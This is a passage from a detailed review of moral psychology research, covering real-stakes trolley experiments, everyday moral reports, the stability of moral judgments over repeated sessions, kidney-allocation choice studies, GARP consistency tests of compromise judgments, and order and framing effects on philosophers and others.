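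That conclusion is too strong. The reported statistics imply that the true figure for the real mice could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 2.7, a range that includes 2.14. The Bayes factor favouring no relationship was 5.6, below the 10 that Bago and colleagues required for strong evidence. The comparison was also uneven, because students in the laboratory had rated the ten dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, while the others had just finished rating them. Each student also made only one choice, which Gawronski and Ng consider a major limitation of many studies of dilemmas and behaviour because a single choice is a noisy measure. However, students who approved of more sacrifices in their ratings pressed the button faster, had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

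In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford object that Bostyn and colleagues measured only what students did or said they would do, not their moral judgments. They also point out that the study was not the first to compare hypothetical and real trolley problems, and cite three earlier papers of their own.

The mouse dilemma resembles the switch case, so it does not test whether people who redirect a real harm would refuse to carry out a real version of the push. Students would press the button whether they were minimizing the number of mice harmed or following a rule that allows people to redirect a threat towards a smaller group, so pressing it does not show how they judged.

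### One person or two

Bostyn and a larger team then replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) tested 438 participants in *Beyond Hypotheticals*, and a later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 participants in two studies. Each participant met three people working with the researchers. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes participants walking up to the third person, looking them in the eyes and pressing a button on their shoulder.

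This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict real choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found a link over a much longer period. He had 301 people decide which participants' $1 bonuses an on-screen trolley should destroy. People who had chosen to save the most lives in hypothetical trolley cases four to five years earlier were more likely to save the most bonuses. However, more than four-fifths of participants always saved the larger number when both tracks held bonuses, perhaps because few people feel strongly about a rule against costing a stranger a dollar.

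In one of the two shock studies, some participants acted up close and others from a distance, but this made no significant difference to their choices. Greene and colleagues think people object to the muscular force used in the trolley push, and pressing a button on a person's shoulder takes hardly any, so the trolley results don't necessarily predict more refusals up close. Making participants drag the third person into place would be a better test.

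Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mainly to spread the harm more evenly. The table shows how each pair of decisions would affect the three people.

| First decision | Second decision | Shocks to the single person | Shocks to each of the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Redirect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redirect | Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
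| Do nothing | Redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A participant who redirects the first shock but not the second may be following one principle throughout, that people should share a burden equally, even though she seems to switch from utilitarianism to following rules. She is not simply minimizing harm, because the even split results in one more shock than redirecting both times. The three people who could be shocked might not agree to it either. The single person would do best if the participant never intervened. If none of the three knew which position they would be in, redirecting both times would give each an average of two-thirds of a shock, compared with one shock each under the even split. They would accept the even split only if they particularly wanted to avoid being the one who got two.

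Participants' explanations show that the usual labels can fit badly. One participant let the pair take the shock because "they have each other", while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Researchers would ordinarily count this as a deontological refusal, but the participant was thinking about how much people would suffer. Another said that fate had decided who sat where and that he or she did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. That could be a moral principle or a wish to stay out of it. Explanations given afterwards can also be rationalizations, as the experiments on matched stories showed, but they still reveal considerations that researchers could then vary, such as whether the pair can see each other.

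### Paying to prevent pain

Many real moral choices set other people's interests against one's own. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), participants received £20 and could spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to reduce or prevent a painful shock to another person. They kept what was left, multiplied by a random number from one to ten, so they could earn up to £200. They met the other person, felt a mild sample shock and then watched recordings of real shocks, which they believed were live video of the person's hand.

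The 20 people who took part kept an average of £12.52 of the £20, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and imagined what they would do. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. When FeldmanHall and colleagues described the experiment to 88 other people, 74% predicted the opposite, that people would be kinder when the shocks were real.

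A second experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues complicates this apparently strong evidence that real stakes change moral choices. The researchers made the imaginary version more detailed in steps, and people kept more money at each step. In the most detailed version, participants met the other person, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 trials, knowing that both the money and the shocks were imaginary. The amount they kept did not differ significantly from the amount kept in the real version. These groups had only 15 and 20 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. Still, much of the original gap seems to have come from how little detail the original imaginary version gave, rather than from the absence of real money.

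The form of the question probably mattered too. The short description asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The real task repeatedly let them pay 40p towards a milder shock and keep 60p. A person could keep £12 of the £20 this way while feeling fairly decent about each decision.

None of this shows a shift from one moral framework to another, because someone may keep the money while believing that it is wrong to do so. To find out whether participants' moral judgments changed, FeldmanHall and colleagues would have had to ask them what they *ought* to pay, preferably both before and after the experiment. A person who kept £12 and still thought she should have paid the full £20 would have given in to temptation. If she thought she owed less than before, her moral judgment would have changed as well, perhaps to excuse what she had done.

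### Pushing a virtual man

Because researchers can't stage a real footbridge case, *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used a virtual reality simulation. Participants wore a headset and stood on a footbridge behind a large man while a trolley approached five people, who shouted for help. Participants had ten seconds to push the man with a joystick or do nothing. Of 20 people, 70% pushed. Of another 20 who read the story, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In a second study with members of the public, 63.3% of 30 people pushed, and 10% of another 30 who read the story called pushing acceptable.

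Francis and colleagues explain this with the theory that people attach learned values to actions but also forecast outcomes. In their view, seeing and hearing the five victims makes their deaths more vivid, so the forecast outweighs the learned dislike of pushing. If so, people can judge the same case by rules on paper and by consequences in virtual reality, which would be a framework shift.

The result may also have more mundane explanations. A voice told participants wearing the headset that they could save the people by pushing the man, and that they should do so now if they were going to. Although it added that the choice was theirs, this drew attention to pushing and gave them less reason to doubt that the plan would work. Participants also knew that nobody would die. Moving a joystick is not much like shoving a heavy man, so it may not have triggered the usual reluctance. A follow-up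 found that using a joystick to answer written dilemmas made no difference, but this rules out only the possibility that the device itself encouraged people to push.

Heart rates rose by about five beats per minute during the virtual dilemma, but people whose heart rates rose more were no less likely to push. Francis and colleagues had predicted, based on dual-process theory, that these people would be less likely to push. The researchers acknowledge that they also measured heart rates in the moments after the decision, when participants watched somebody die.

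Other experiments generally agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In most of the footbridge experiments it lists, between 43% and 75% of people pushed. One of the larger experiments, with 107 participants, found that 43% pushed in virtual reality and 30.8% on paper, a much smaller gap than Francis and colleagues found. People in virtual reality also gave more reasons that concerned others, while those who read the dilemma gave more reasons that concerned themselves. This fits the idea that a vivid scene draws attention to the victims. To test for a framework shift, researchers could vary the number of people on the track. If virtual reality makes people count lives, that number should affect their decisions more in virtual reality than on paper.

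### What people report from daily life

*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* distinguishes *experimental realism*, the degree to which participants take a situation seriously, from *mundane realism*, the degree to which it resembles what they meet every day. Experiments with live mice have experimental realism but lack mundane realism.

In *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues studied mundane situations by contacting 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada by phone at five random times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Liberals and conservatives were both very concerned about harm and care, fairness, authority and honesty, according to UIC Today's *Morality not tied to religious beliefs, study finds*.

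Reports made soon after an event rely less on memory than an end-of-month questionnaire would. They also let researchers follow the same person from one event to the next. Hofmann and colleagues found evidence of moral contagion, in which people who benefit from a good deed become more likely to do one, and of moral licensing, in which people who have done a good deed become less likely to do another. Licensing depends on the person's own record rather than on the needs of whoever comes next. Some people might defend it by saying they have already done their share, while others would call that an excuse.

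Researchers cannot tell from a report that a woman lied to her boss whether she thinks lying is wrong in itself, regrets the damage, or believes her boss would have forgiven her. Most good and bad deeds also involve no dilemma. A man who returns a lost wallet, for example, may never have considered keeping it.

On "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on the website Reddit, people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) used machine learning and surveys to analyse 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that they sorted the conflicts into 29 types. The most frequent type concerned relational obligations, or what people owe each other as relatives, friends or partners. Other types included broken promises and invasions of privacy. Over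 80% of the posts involved people with an identifiable relationship, a detail the trolley cases deliberately leave out.

Conflicts like these rarely resemble sacrificial dilemmas. An article from the Australian National University (ANU) about another study of the forum, covering 100,000 dilemmas, describes life-and-death decisions as rare in everyday life and suggests that social scientists pay more attention to minor conflicts. Some of those conflicts may have a similar structure on a smaller scale, as when a couple leave one quarrelsome uncle off the guest list so that everyone else can enjoy the wedding. But the uncle will find out and may stop speaking to them. The footbridge dilemma has no such aftermath, because the man who is pushed dies. The researchers on that study also sometimes disagreed about what counted as a moral issue, since some posts may be about etiquette.

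Yudkin and colleagues found that commenters judged breaches of trust, such as lying and cheating, more harshly on average than acts of harm. This does not mean that people generally consider a lie worse than an injury, because the harms on the forum may be relatively mild. Someone who has badly hurt another person is unlikely to ask strangers whether it was wrong. Posters also tell only their own side, and commenters can read other comments before they answer.

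A harsh verdict on a lie also doesn't show which moral framework the commenter used, although comments often include reasons, which a bare rating does not. Some people comment on many posts, so researchers could check whether the same person appeals to honesty in one case and to consequences in another. But the two posts will differ in dozens of other ways. To find out which difference changed the person's reasoning, researchers would have to rewrite one detail of a real post and ask the same person again.

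## Repeated tests of the same people

Someone who gives a new answer to a rewritten dilemma may be responding to the rewriting, but she might also have changed her answer after rereading the original. To find out how often that happens, researchers give people the identical case on different days. The share of answers that change is called response instability.

### Stable rankings and unstable answers

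Psychologists usually summarize such tests with the correlation between two sessions. The correlation is high when people who gave higher ratings than others in the first session do so again in the second. The table shows ratings by six imaginary people who were asked twice, a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. The scale runs from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not).

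| | Amy | Bill | Cara | Dan | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Second week | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

All six changed their ratings, and Cara and Dan reversed their verdicts by crossing the midpoint of 4. Yet the correlation is 0.79, above the 0.70 that psychologists often consider adequate for a questionnaire. The calculation uses each rating's difference from the average of 4. The products of each person's two differences add up to 22, the squared differences for either week add up to 28, and 22/28 is 0.79. The correlation is high because the people with the strongest views stayed near their end of the scale.

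Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of only one earlier study that directly tested the stability of moral judgments, by Helzer and colleagues (2017). Participants said whether each of five sacrifices was appropriate, and some of them answered again at least eight days later. Their average answers correlated at 0.66 across the two sessions, which Helzer and colleagues took as a sign of high consistency. But a person's average can stay the same even when individual answers change. Someone who approves of only the first two sacrifices in one session and only the last two in the other has the same average both times, despite changing four of her five answers.

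Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore counted the changes as well. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas 6–8 days apart, changing the characters' names to make the stories less recognizable. The correlation, averaged over the dilemmas, was again 0.66. People changed 49% of their ratings, by about two points on average, and 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint. These reversals averaged 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, well above the two points of a shift from 3 to 5. They did not come from just a few unreliable people, since 54% of participants reversed at least one verdict.

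The dilemmas also show that a correlation is a poor measure of how many ratings changed. People changed only 30% of their ratings in a dilemma about an organ transplant, compared with 51% in the crying baby dilemma, but the correlation was lower for the transplant (0.61) than for the baby (0.74). If most people strongly opposed the transplant, their ratings would have been similar to begin with, and a few large changes would have been enough to disrupt the ranking.

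If a researcher used a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarians or deontologists, about one in seven would get a different label if retested a week later. Averages over large groups are more reliable, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. For example, random changes could not have produced the 30-point gap between the switch and footbridge cases on the Moral Machine website.

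People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compares them with answers to two questionnaires about general moral values and reports similar stability on three measures. Opinions may be more stable when people see an issue as a moral one. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, tested this in five studies covering 19 topics and found overall support, though the effect varied by topic.

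Scores that combine many answers, such as the CNI model's measures of sensitivity to consequences and norms, can be more stable than answers to a single case. A person can therefore have a lasting tendency to favour consequences and still waver over a particular case.

### Reasons for changing

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third session, again about a week later, to see whether they had changed their answers for good reasons. Of these participants, 241 gave usable answers.

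Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected changes based on reasons to last. But people who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about 4.9 times the odds of others of reversing it again. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist, but this result does not support so strong a conclusion. Only 12% of all verdicts reversed between the second and third sessions. Combined with the odds, this suggests that very roughly a third of the earlier reversals were reversed again, so many of the new verdicts may have lasted at least a week.

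Answers also became somewhat more stable. The average correlation rose to 0.74 between the second and third sessions, and the share of changed ratings fell to 43%. People may have been settling on a view or remembering their previous answers. Some of the least consistent participants may also have dropped out.

In the third session, 46.5% of participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone outside the study, and 16.2% said this had changed their mind about at least one. These people accounted for only 17–19% of the changes. Measures of open-mindedness and reflective thinking were poor predictors of who would change. This is evidence against the idea that people changed their judgments mainly because of reasons, but the questions covered only thinking and discussion outside the study. Someone who noticed a new consideration while rereading a dilemma would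 not have counted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a better test, which is to give people arguments against their judgments between sessions.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

With only two or three sessions, researchers cannot easily tell someone who changed her mind once from someone who wavers all the time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), held up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose 60 times which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled.

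Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another, who repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people departed from their own usual choice about 1% of the time or less. For controversial pairs, they did so about 10–18% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their choice on any of the six pairs.

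These figures understate how often a person's answers differ between two sessions. Someone who departs from her usual choice at random 14% of the time will give different answers in about 24% of pairs of sessions (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. The larger study asked people to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. For the controversial pairs, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 11–14 seconds compared with 9–10 otherwise. Unstable answers were most common when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

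In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. The six repeated pairs appeared twice in each session. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain five more years of life than the second, but all seven other features favoured the second, who had two children, no criminal record and a much longer wait. In a harder pair, four features favoured each patient. One had waited longer and had committed no serious crimes, while the other had more children and would live longer with the kidney. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was lowest for the easy pairs.

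People were less stable when a choice was close by their own standards, when they used more features to decide and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is therefore more than random noise. However, random noise would also affect close choices most. Both kidney studies estimate how close a choice is with a standard formula:

probability of choosing patient A = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B)),

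where a patient's score is the sum of their features, each multiplied by its importance to the person choosing. If A scores 3 points higher than B, the person chooses A 95% of the time. If A scores only half a point higher, she chooses A 62% of the time. She would therefore depart from her usual choice 5% of the time in the easy case and 38% in the close one, without ever changing her view of what matters.

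The link between difficulty and instability is also partly built into the method. When someone answers erratically, the formula assigns little importance to every feature, which makes all of that person's choices look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling everyone's estimates to the same size, and they still found that close choices were less stable.

### A changed answer and a changed decision model

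A person's answers could vary because she applies the same standards unevenly, or because her standards have changed. To separate these possibilities, Keswani and colleagues built a statistical model of how each person decided in each session, based on her answers. They then compared the predictions of each person's models from different sessions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. They call disagreement between these predictions *model instability*. Response instability concerns only the person's actual answers to the repeated pairs.

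They divided participants at the midpoint of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Decision model | People | How their decisions developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more features, then also relied increasingly on the most important one |
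| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed how much each one mattered |

The two kinds of instability had a correlation of 0.65. People's answers may change because their standards change, but erratic answers would also produce a different model in each session even if the person's standards stayed the same.

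The same problem affects a comparison by Boerstler and colleagues. In their larger study, models built from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, compared with 89% for simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that real people changed how they decided. But the simulated people never wavered over close choices, so wavering alone could explain the gap.

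They were also surprised that models of two different people agreed almost as often, on 73% of choices. The models of different people used data from all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used data from one session each. Having less data made the single-session models less accurate, which lowered their agreement. The similar rates therefore don't show that people resemble strangers nearly as much as they resemble themselves.

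Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change. The more time passed between two sessions, the less a person's models agreed (a correlation of −0.12). Constant noise would not explain this decline, because it would reduce agreement equally whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. The effect is small, though, and growing fatigue might also explain it.

### Effects on AI predictions

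Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict people's choices, as a developer might to build a system that reflects the moral views of patients or doctors. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision models were both unstable than for people whose answers and decision models were both stable. When the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

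A more capable AI model could not eliminate all these errors. If someone departs from her usual choice at random 20% of the time, a system that always predicts her usual choice will be wrong about 20% of the time, so its errors do not necessarily mean that it has her values wrong. For the least stable group, however, predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed since training, which constant noise would not cause. If those people's views were changing, the system had been trained on views they no longer held.

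Boerstler and colleagues point out a further difficulty for developers. The choices that reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another are close ones, which people also make least consistently. Some people may be indifferent between the two patients, and they could choose differently each time while holding a stable view.

### Telling learning from noise

Many participants in the kidney study used fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading everything. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. An AI developer would want to follow the later choices if people had learned something, and the earlier ones if they were tired.

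Asking people to explain their answers would help, but their explanations can be inaccurate. Keswani and colleagues asked those who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. Reported and actual influence differed most among people with the most stable answers, who relied on few features but tended to name more.

Researchers can also check whether answers to different questions change together. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, gave 66 students a questionnaire about moral values six times in one sitting of about 25 minutes. Students marked their answers on a slider, which made it hard to repeat an earlier answer exactly. Answers about harm and fairness tended to rise and fall together, and so did answers about loyalty, authority and purity. Imprecise use of the slider alone should have produced changes that were unrelated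 from question to question. The changes were small, but they suggest that the importance people attach to a whole group of values can vary from minute to minute. The students received no new arguments between questionnaires, so a coordinated change in answers is not necessarily a sign of learning.

The evidence of learning would be strongest if the new answer lasted, the person applied the same consideration to similar cases, and she still preferred the new answer after seeing both answers side by side. None of these studies tested all three.

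### Why a reversal is not a framework shift

Suppose that someone in the scoring model gives lives and rules equal weight, and she judges an act that saves a net four lives but breaks a rule. If she rates the seriousness of the breach at 3.9 one Monday and 4.1 the next, she will approve of the act the first time and condemn it the second. Her framework has not changed, because she gave lives and rules the same weights both times.

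To detect a framework shift, researchers need to give each person many different cases per session and see which considerations affect the answers. The kidney studies come close to this. If years of life gained decided most of a person's choices in one session and time on the waiting list decided most of them in the next, that person would have moved from judging by consequences towards a rule of first come, first served. The least stable group did change how much weight they gave to different features, but 60 answers per session are few for estimating the weights of eight features, especially when the answers are erratic. Researchers could simulate people with fixed standards who waver as often as the real participants did on the repeated pairs. If the real participants' models changed more than the simulated ones, wavering alone could not explain the change.

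## Whether the shifts follow a consistent pattern

A person can waver over close cases and still apply a single ranking of outcomes. To test whether someone applies a single ranking, researchers need many related choices from that person, with enough overlap that the choices could contradict each other. The usual sacrificial dilemmas don't work well for this because they offer only two answers and rarely repeat the same problem with different numbers.

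### A dilemma that allows compromise

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) designed a dilemma with more than two answers. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. It can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which will kill soldiers from both sides, or bomb B's cities, which will kill civilians but make B surrender sooner. It can also do some of each. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb any cities, 3 million if it kills 2 million civilians, and almost none if it kills 4 million civilians.

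1,745 American adults chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them in 21 versions of a scenario with different numbers. Killing the maximum number of civilians always led to the fewest deaths overall, so a utilitarian would choose that every time. Someone with an absolute rule against bombing civilians would never kill any. Fifteen versions included compromises, and the other six offered only the two extremes. Everyone judged all 21 versions twice, with different information about who had supported the war.

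Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise in at least one of the two rounds. Few of these choices can have been misclicks, because people who compromised in a round did so in about nine of the 15 versions that allowed it.

### How GARP detects a contradiction

Compromises could still be arbitrary, so Guzmán and colleagues used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether each participant's compromises were consistent. The table shows how a participant could fail this test.

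| | If A does no bombing | If A bombs as much as it can | Participant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First war | 5 million soldiers die | 4 million civilians die | Bomb |
| Second war | 7 million soldiers die | 2 million civilians die | Do not bomb |

In the first war, she would rather have 4 million civilians die than 5 million soldiers. She presumably also thinks that 2 million civilian deaths are better than 4 million, and that 5 million soldiers' deaths are better than 7 million. So she should prefer 2 million civilian deaths to 7 million soldiers' deaths. In the second war, she chooses the 7 million soldiers' deaths instead, so no single ranking of outcomes could produce both choices.

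GARP extends this reasoning to any number of choices. If some choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one outcome is at least as good as another, no other choice may imply that it is worse. Guzmán and colleagues counted survivors rather than deaths, but the two choices in the table break the rule either way. The researchers also had to assume that people always prefer more survivors of one kind if the number of the other kind stays the same. Without some assumption like this, nobody could break the rule, because someone indifferent between all outcomes could choose anything.

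A few choices can produce many violations. In an example from Guzmán and colleagues, three choices link five outcomes in a circle, which counts as 15 violations. A person could commit up to 152 violations over the 21 versions.

The next table compares participants with simulated people in the round where neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war. One simulated group picked answers at random. Another responded to the numbers as participants did on average, but drew each answer separately from the whole group's answers. A third copied participants with perfect records, but made one random mistake.

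| | No violations | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated people with one mistake | 39% | 1 |
| Simulated people who responded to the numbers | About 0% | 45 |
| Simulated people who chose at random | About 0% | 61 |

In the other rounds, 77% or 78% of participants had no violations. These figures include people who chose the same extreme every time and so could not contradict themselves. Among the people who compromised, and so could contradict themselves, 58–64% had no violations, depending on the round. This is the best evidence that people's moral judgments can follow a consistent pattern even when they change from case to case.

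Guzmán and colleagues conclude that an unconscious "moral trade-off system" weighs the competing values and picks the best available outcome. They argue that nobody could get such results by deliberate reasoning, because a person would have to track up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. They also say that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP.

But at least one simple rule could produce a perfect record. Suppose a participant always takes the middle option on the list or, if there are two, the one that saves more soldiers. In all 21 versions, she would make the same choices as someone who multiplied civilians spared by soldiers saved and picked the largest product, breaking ties in favour of soldiers. Her record would therefore be perfect, even though she had barely thought about the numbers. Most participants cannot have followed this rule, because on average they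 saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, a perfect record shows only that a person's choices fit one ranking, not that she reached them by unconscious weighing.

### Who had agreed to the war

In the first description of the war, B's rulers had started it against the civilians' will, and both armies had forced their soldiers to fight. Each participant judged this war and one other, which was either a war the civilians supported or one in which the soldiers had volunteered.

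Guzmán and colleagues estimated how much weight the average participant gave to civilians in each case. With one of their estimates rounded, their formula for how right an outcome seems is

rightness = √(*α* × civilians spared) + √((1 − *α*) × soldiers saved),

where *α* is the weight on civilians. A value of 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. Because of the square roots, each additional survivor of one kind adds less than the one before, so saving some of each can seem better than saving everyone of one kind. The table applies the formula to a war that threatens 6 million soldiers, all of whom A could save by killing 3 million civilians.

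| Who supported the war | Weight on civilians (*α*) | Civilians killed | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians but not soldiers | 0.49 | 2.0 million | 4.1 million |
| Neither | 0.61 | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |
| Soldiers but not civilians | 0.80 | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |

The averages reflect what individuals did. Across all 21 versions, 69% of participants never protected a group less when it opposed the war than when it supported the war. Fewer than 1% of simulated people who responded only to the numbers did the same. Of the participants who changed their judgments between the two wars, 49% had no GARP violations in either war, and 86% had no more than seven in each.

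The change in *α* looks like a framework shift, because people gave different weights to the same lives. But they could also have applied one principle throughout, for example that people who choose to take part in a war have less claim to protection from it. That principle resembles agreement-based judgment because both treat consent as relevant. However, civilians who support a war have not agreed to be bombed, and some participants may have blamed them for the fighting instead.

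The instructions probably made coherent answers easier to give. Before the second round, Guzmán and colleagues told participants that only the attitude of the civilians or the soldiers had changed. This was a strong hint to anyone who wondered what to do differently. In a stricter test, participants would read about the two wars on different days, with consent mentioned only in passing.

### Greene's objection

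Guzmán and colleagues presented the compromises as evidence against dual-process theory. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene had suggested that moral dilemmas feel impossible to resolve because the emotional alarm against harming someone acts as an absolute prohibition, which people cannot trade off against other values. They called this speculative and asked for tests. If they were right, people should either refuse to kill any civilians or override the alarm and minimize deaths, but a compromise such as killing 2 million civilians instead of 4 million does neither.

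In a 2023 letter, Greene responded that dual-process theory allows for compromise. He cited his earlier work with Amitai Shenhav on how the brain integrates emotional reactions with estimates of costs and benefits. On this version of the theory, two processes can produce competing responses without one necessarily overriding the other.

Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argued in *Reply to Greene* that he had missed their main point, which was that people's compromises were consistent with each other. They argued that a theory that merely allows compromises does not explain why they satisfy GARP. They added that the work on integration tested only extreme options and gave no way to calculate how many civilians someone would sacrifice.

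They are right that the 2012 proposal fits these results badly, but their claim that *no* version of dual-process theory could explain them is harder to defend. Greene's theory needs a more precise account of how the two responses combine. Still, if each response has a strength and a person weighs them in a regular way, her choices could satisfy GARP too. The war scenario may also be a poor place to look for an absolute demand, because participants said what a foreign country should do with its bombers, which involves no personal force. An equivalent study of pushing would be a better test, though it is hard to imagine a compromise between pushing a man and leaving him alone.

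### Philosophers and the order of cases

People's judgments also change for reasons that few would defend, such as the order in which they read two dilemmas, which doesn't alter what is at stake in either. People who read the footbridge case first are more likely to judge the two trolley cases alike, mostly because diverting the trolley in the switch case seems worse to them when they have just considered pushing a man.

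Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though many of them have known the trolley cases for years. This was true for trolley cases, comparisons of harmful acts with failures to help, and cases of moral luck, such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom happens to kill somebody.

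Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants which general principles they accepted after reading all the cases, when everyone had the same information. The order of the cases still influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes means from side effects. So learning from the first case, such as noticing after reading about the push that diverting a trolley also kills a man, may not fully explain the philosophers' shifts. Order did not affect their view of the principle that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. The pattern was reversed among non-philosophers, so the evidence about principles is less regular than the evidence about cases.

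In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were encouraged to consider arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case.

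Participants also judged a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease threatens 800 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 of them, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read that 600 people would die under the first programme, which means the same thing. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

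Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics to the order of the trolley cases and the wording of the disease problem. The fifteen-second delay and the instructions did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they knew the problems, already had a stable opinion about them or were experts on them. More time or real expertise might still reduce the effects, because fifteen seconds is a short time to reflect and people may overstate their expertise. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found another influence that training does not remove. Philosophers' moral judgments depended on whether a story was about the reader or someone else, and this effect was about as large as in other people but in the opposite direction.

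Order effects can come from an effort to be consistent with an earlier answer. Someone who has just condemned the push may feel that she has to condemn the diversion as well, since both kill one person to save five. If she had started with the diversion, she would have had no such commitment.

### Judging one option or comparing two

Bartels found that people can reverse their view of a policy when they see an alternative next to it. In one of his problems, 600 children will die of a disease unless officials vaccinate them, but the vaccine will kill 480. One official refuses to vaccinate because she does not want to kill any children, while another compares the death tolls and decides to vaccinate.

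In the first study, 48 students rated the officials' decisions on separate pages. About two months later, 32 of them rated the two decisions side by side. The table shows average approval on a scale from 1 to 8. Students with a protected value thought the harm was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits.

| | Vaccinating, rated separately | Not vaccinating, rated separately | Vaccinating, rated together | Not vaccinating, rated together |
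|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a protected value | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Other students | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 2.9 |

Students with a protected value preferred inaction when they rated the decisions separately and vaccination when they rated them together. This was the largest shift among the seven problems. Across all the problems for which students had a protected value, their average approval of action and inaction was about equal when the options were on separate pages (4.3 and 4.1), but they clearly favoured action when the options were side by side.

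The page about refusing mentioned only that the vaccine would kill some children, but the page about vaccinating gave both numbers. The comparison therefore gave students no new information about vaccinating, yet their approval of it rose sharply. They probably just found it easier to see that refusing would lead to 120 more deaths. Ordinary wavering over two months could not explain an average change of three points in one direction. The groups were small, though, and having seen the problems before might also have influenced the students.

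Consequentialists can argue that the comparison corrected a mistake, because people dropped their objection once they saw that it would lead to more deaths. People who believe in moral rules can reply that putting two death tolls next to each other distracts from what each official did. The experiment cannot show which judgment is better, but it does show that people's answers about vaccination depend on how the options are laid out on the page.

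### Foreign languages

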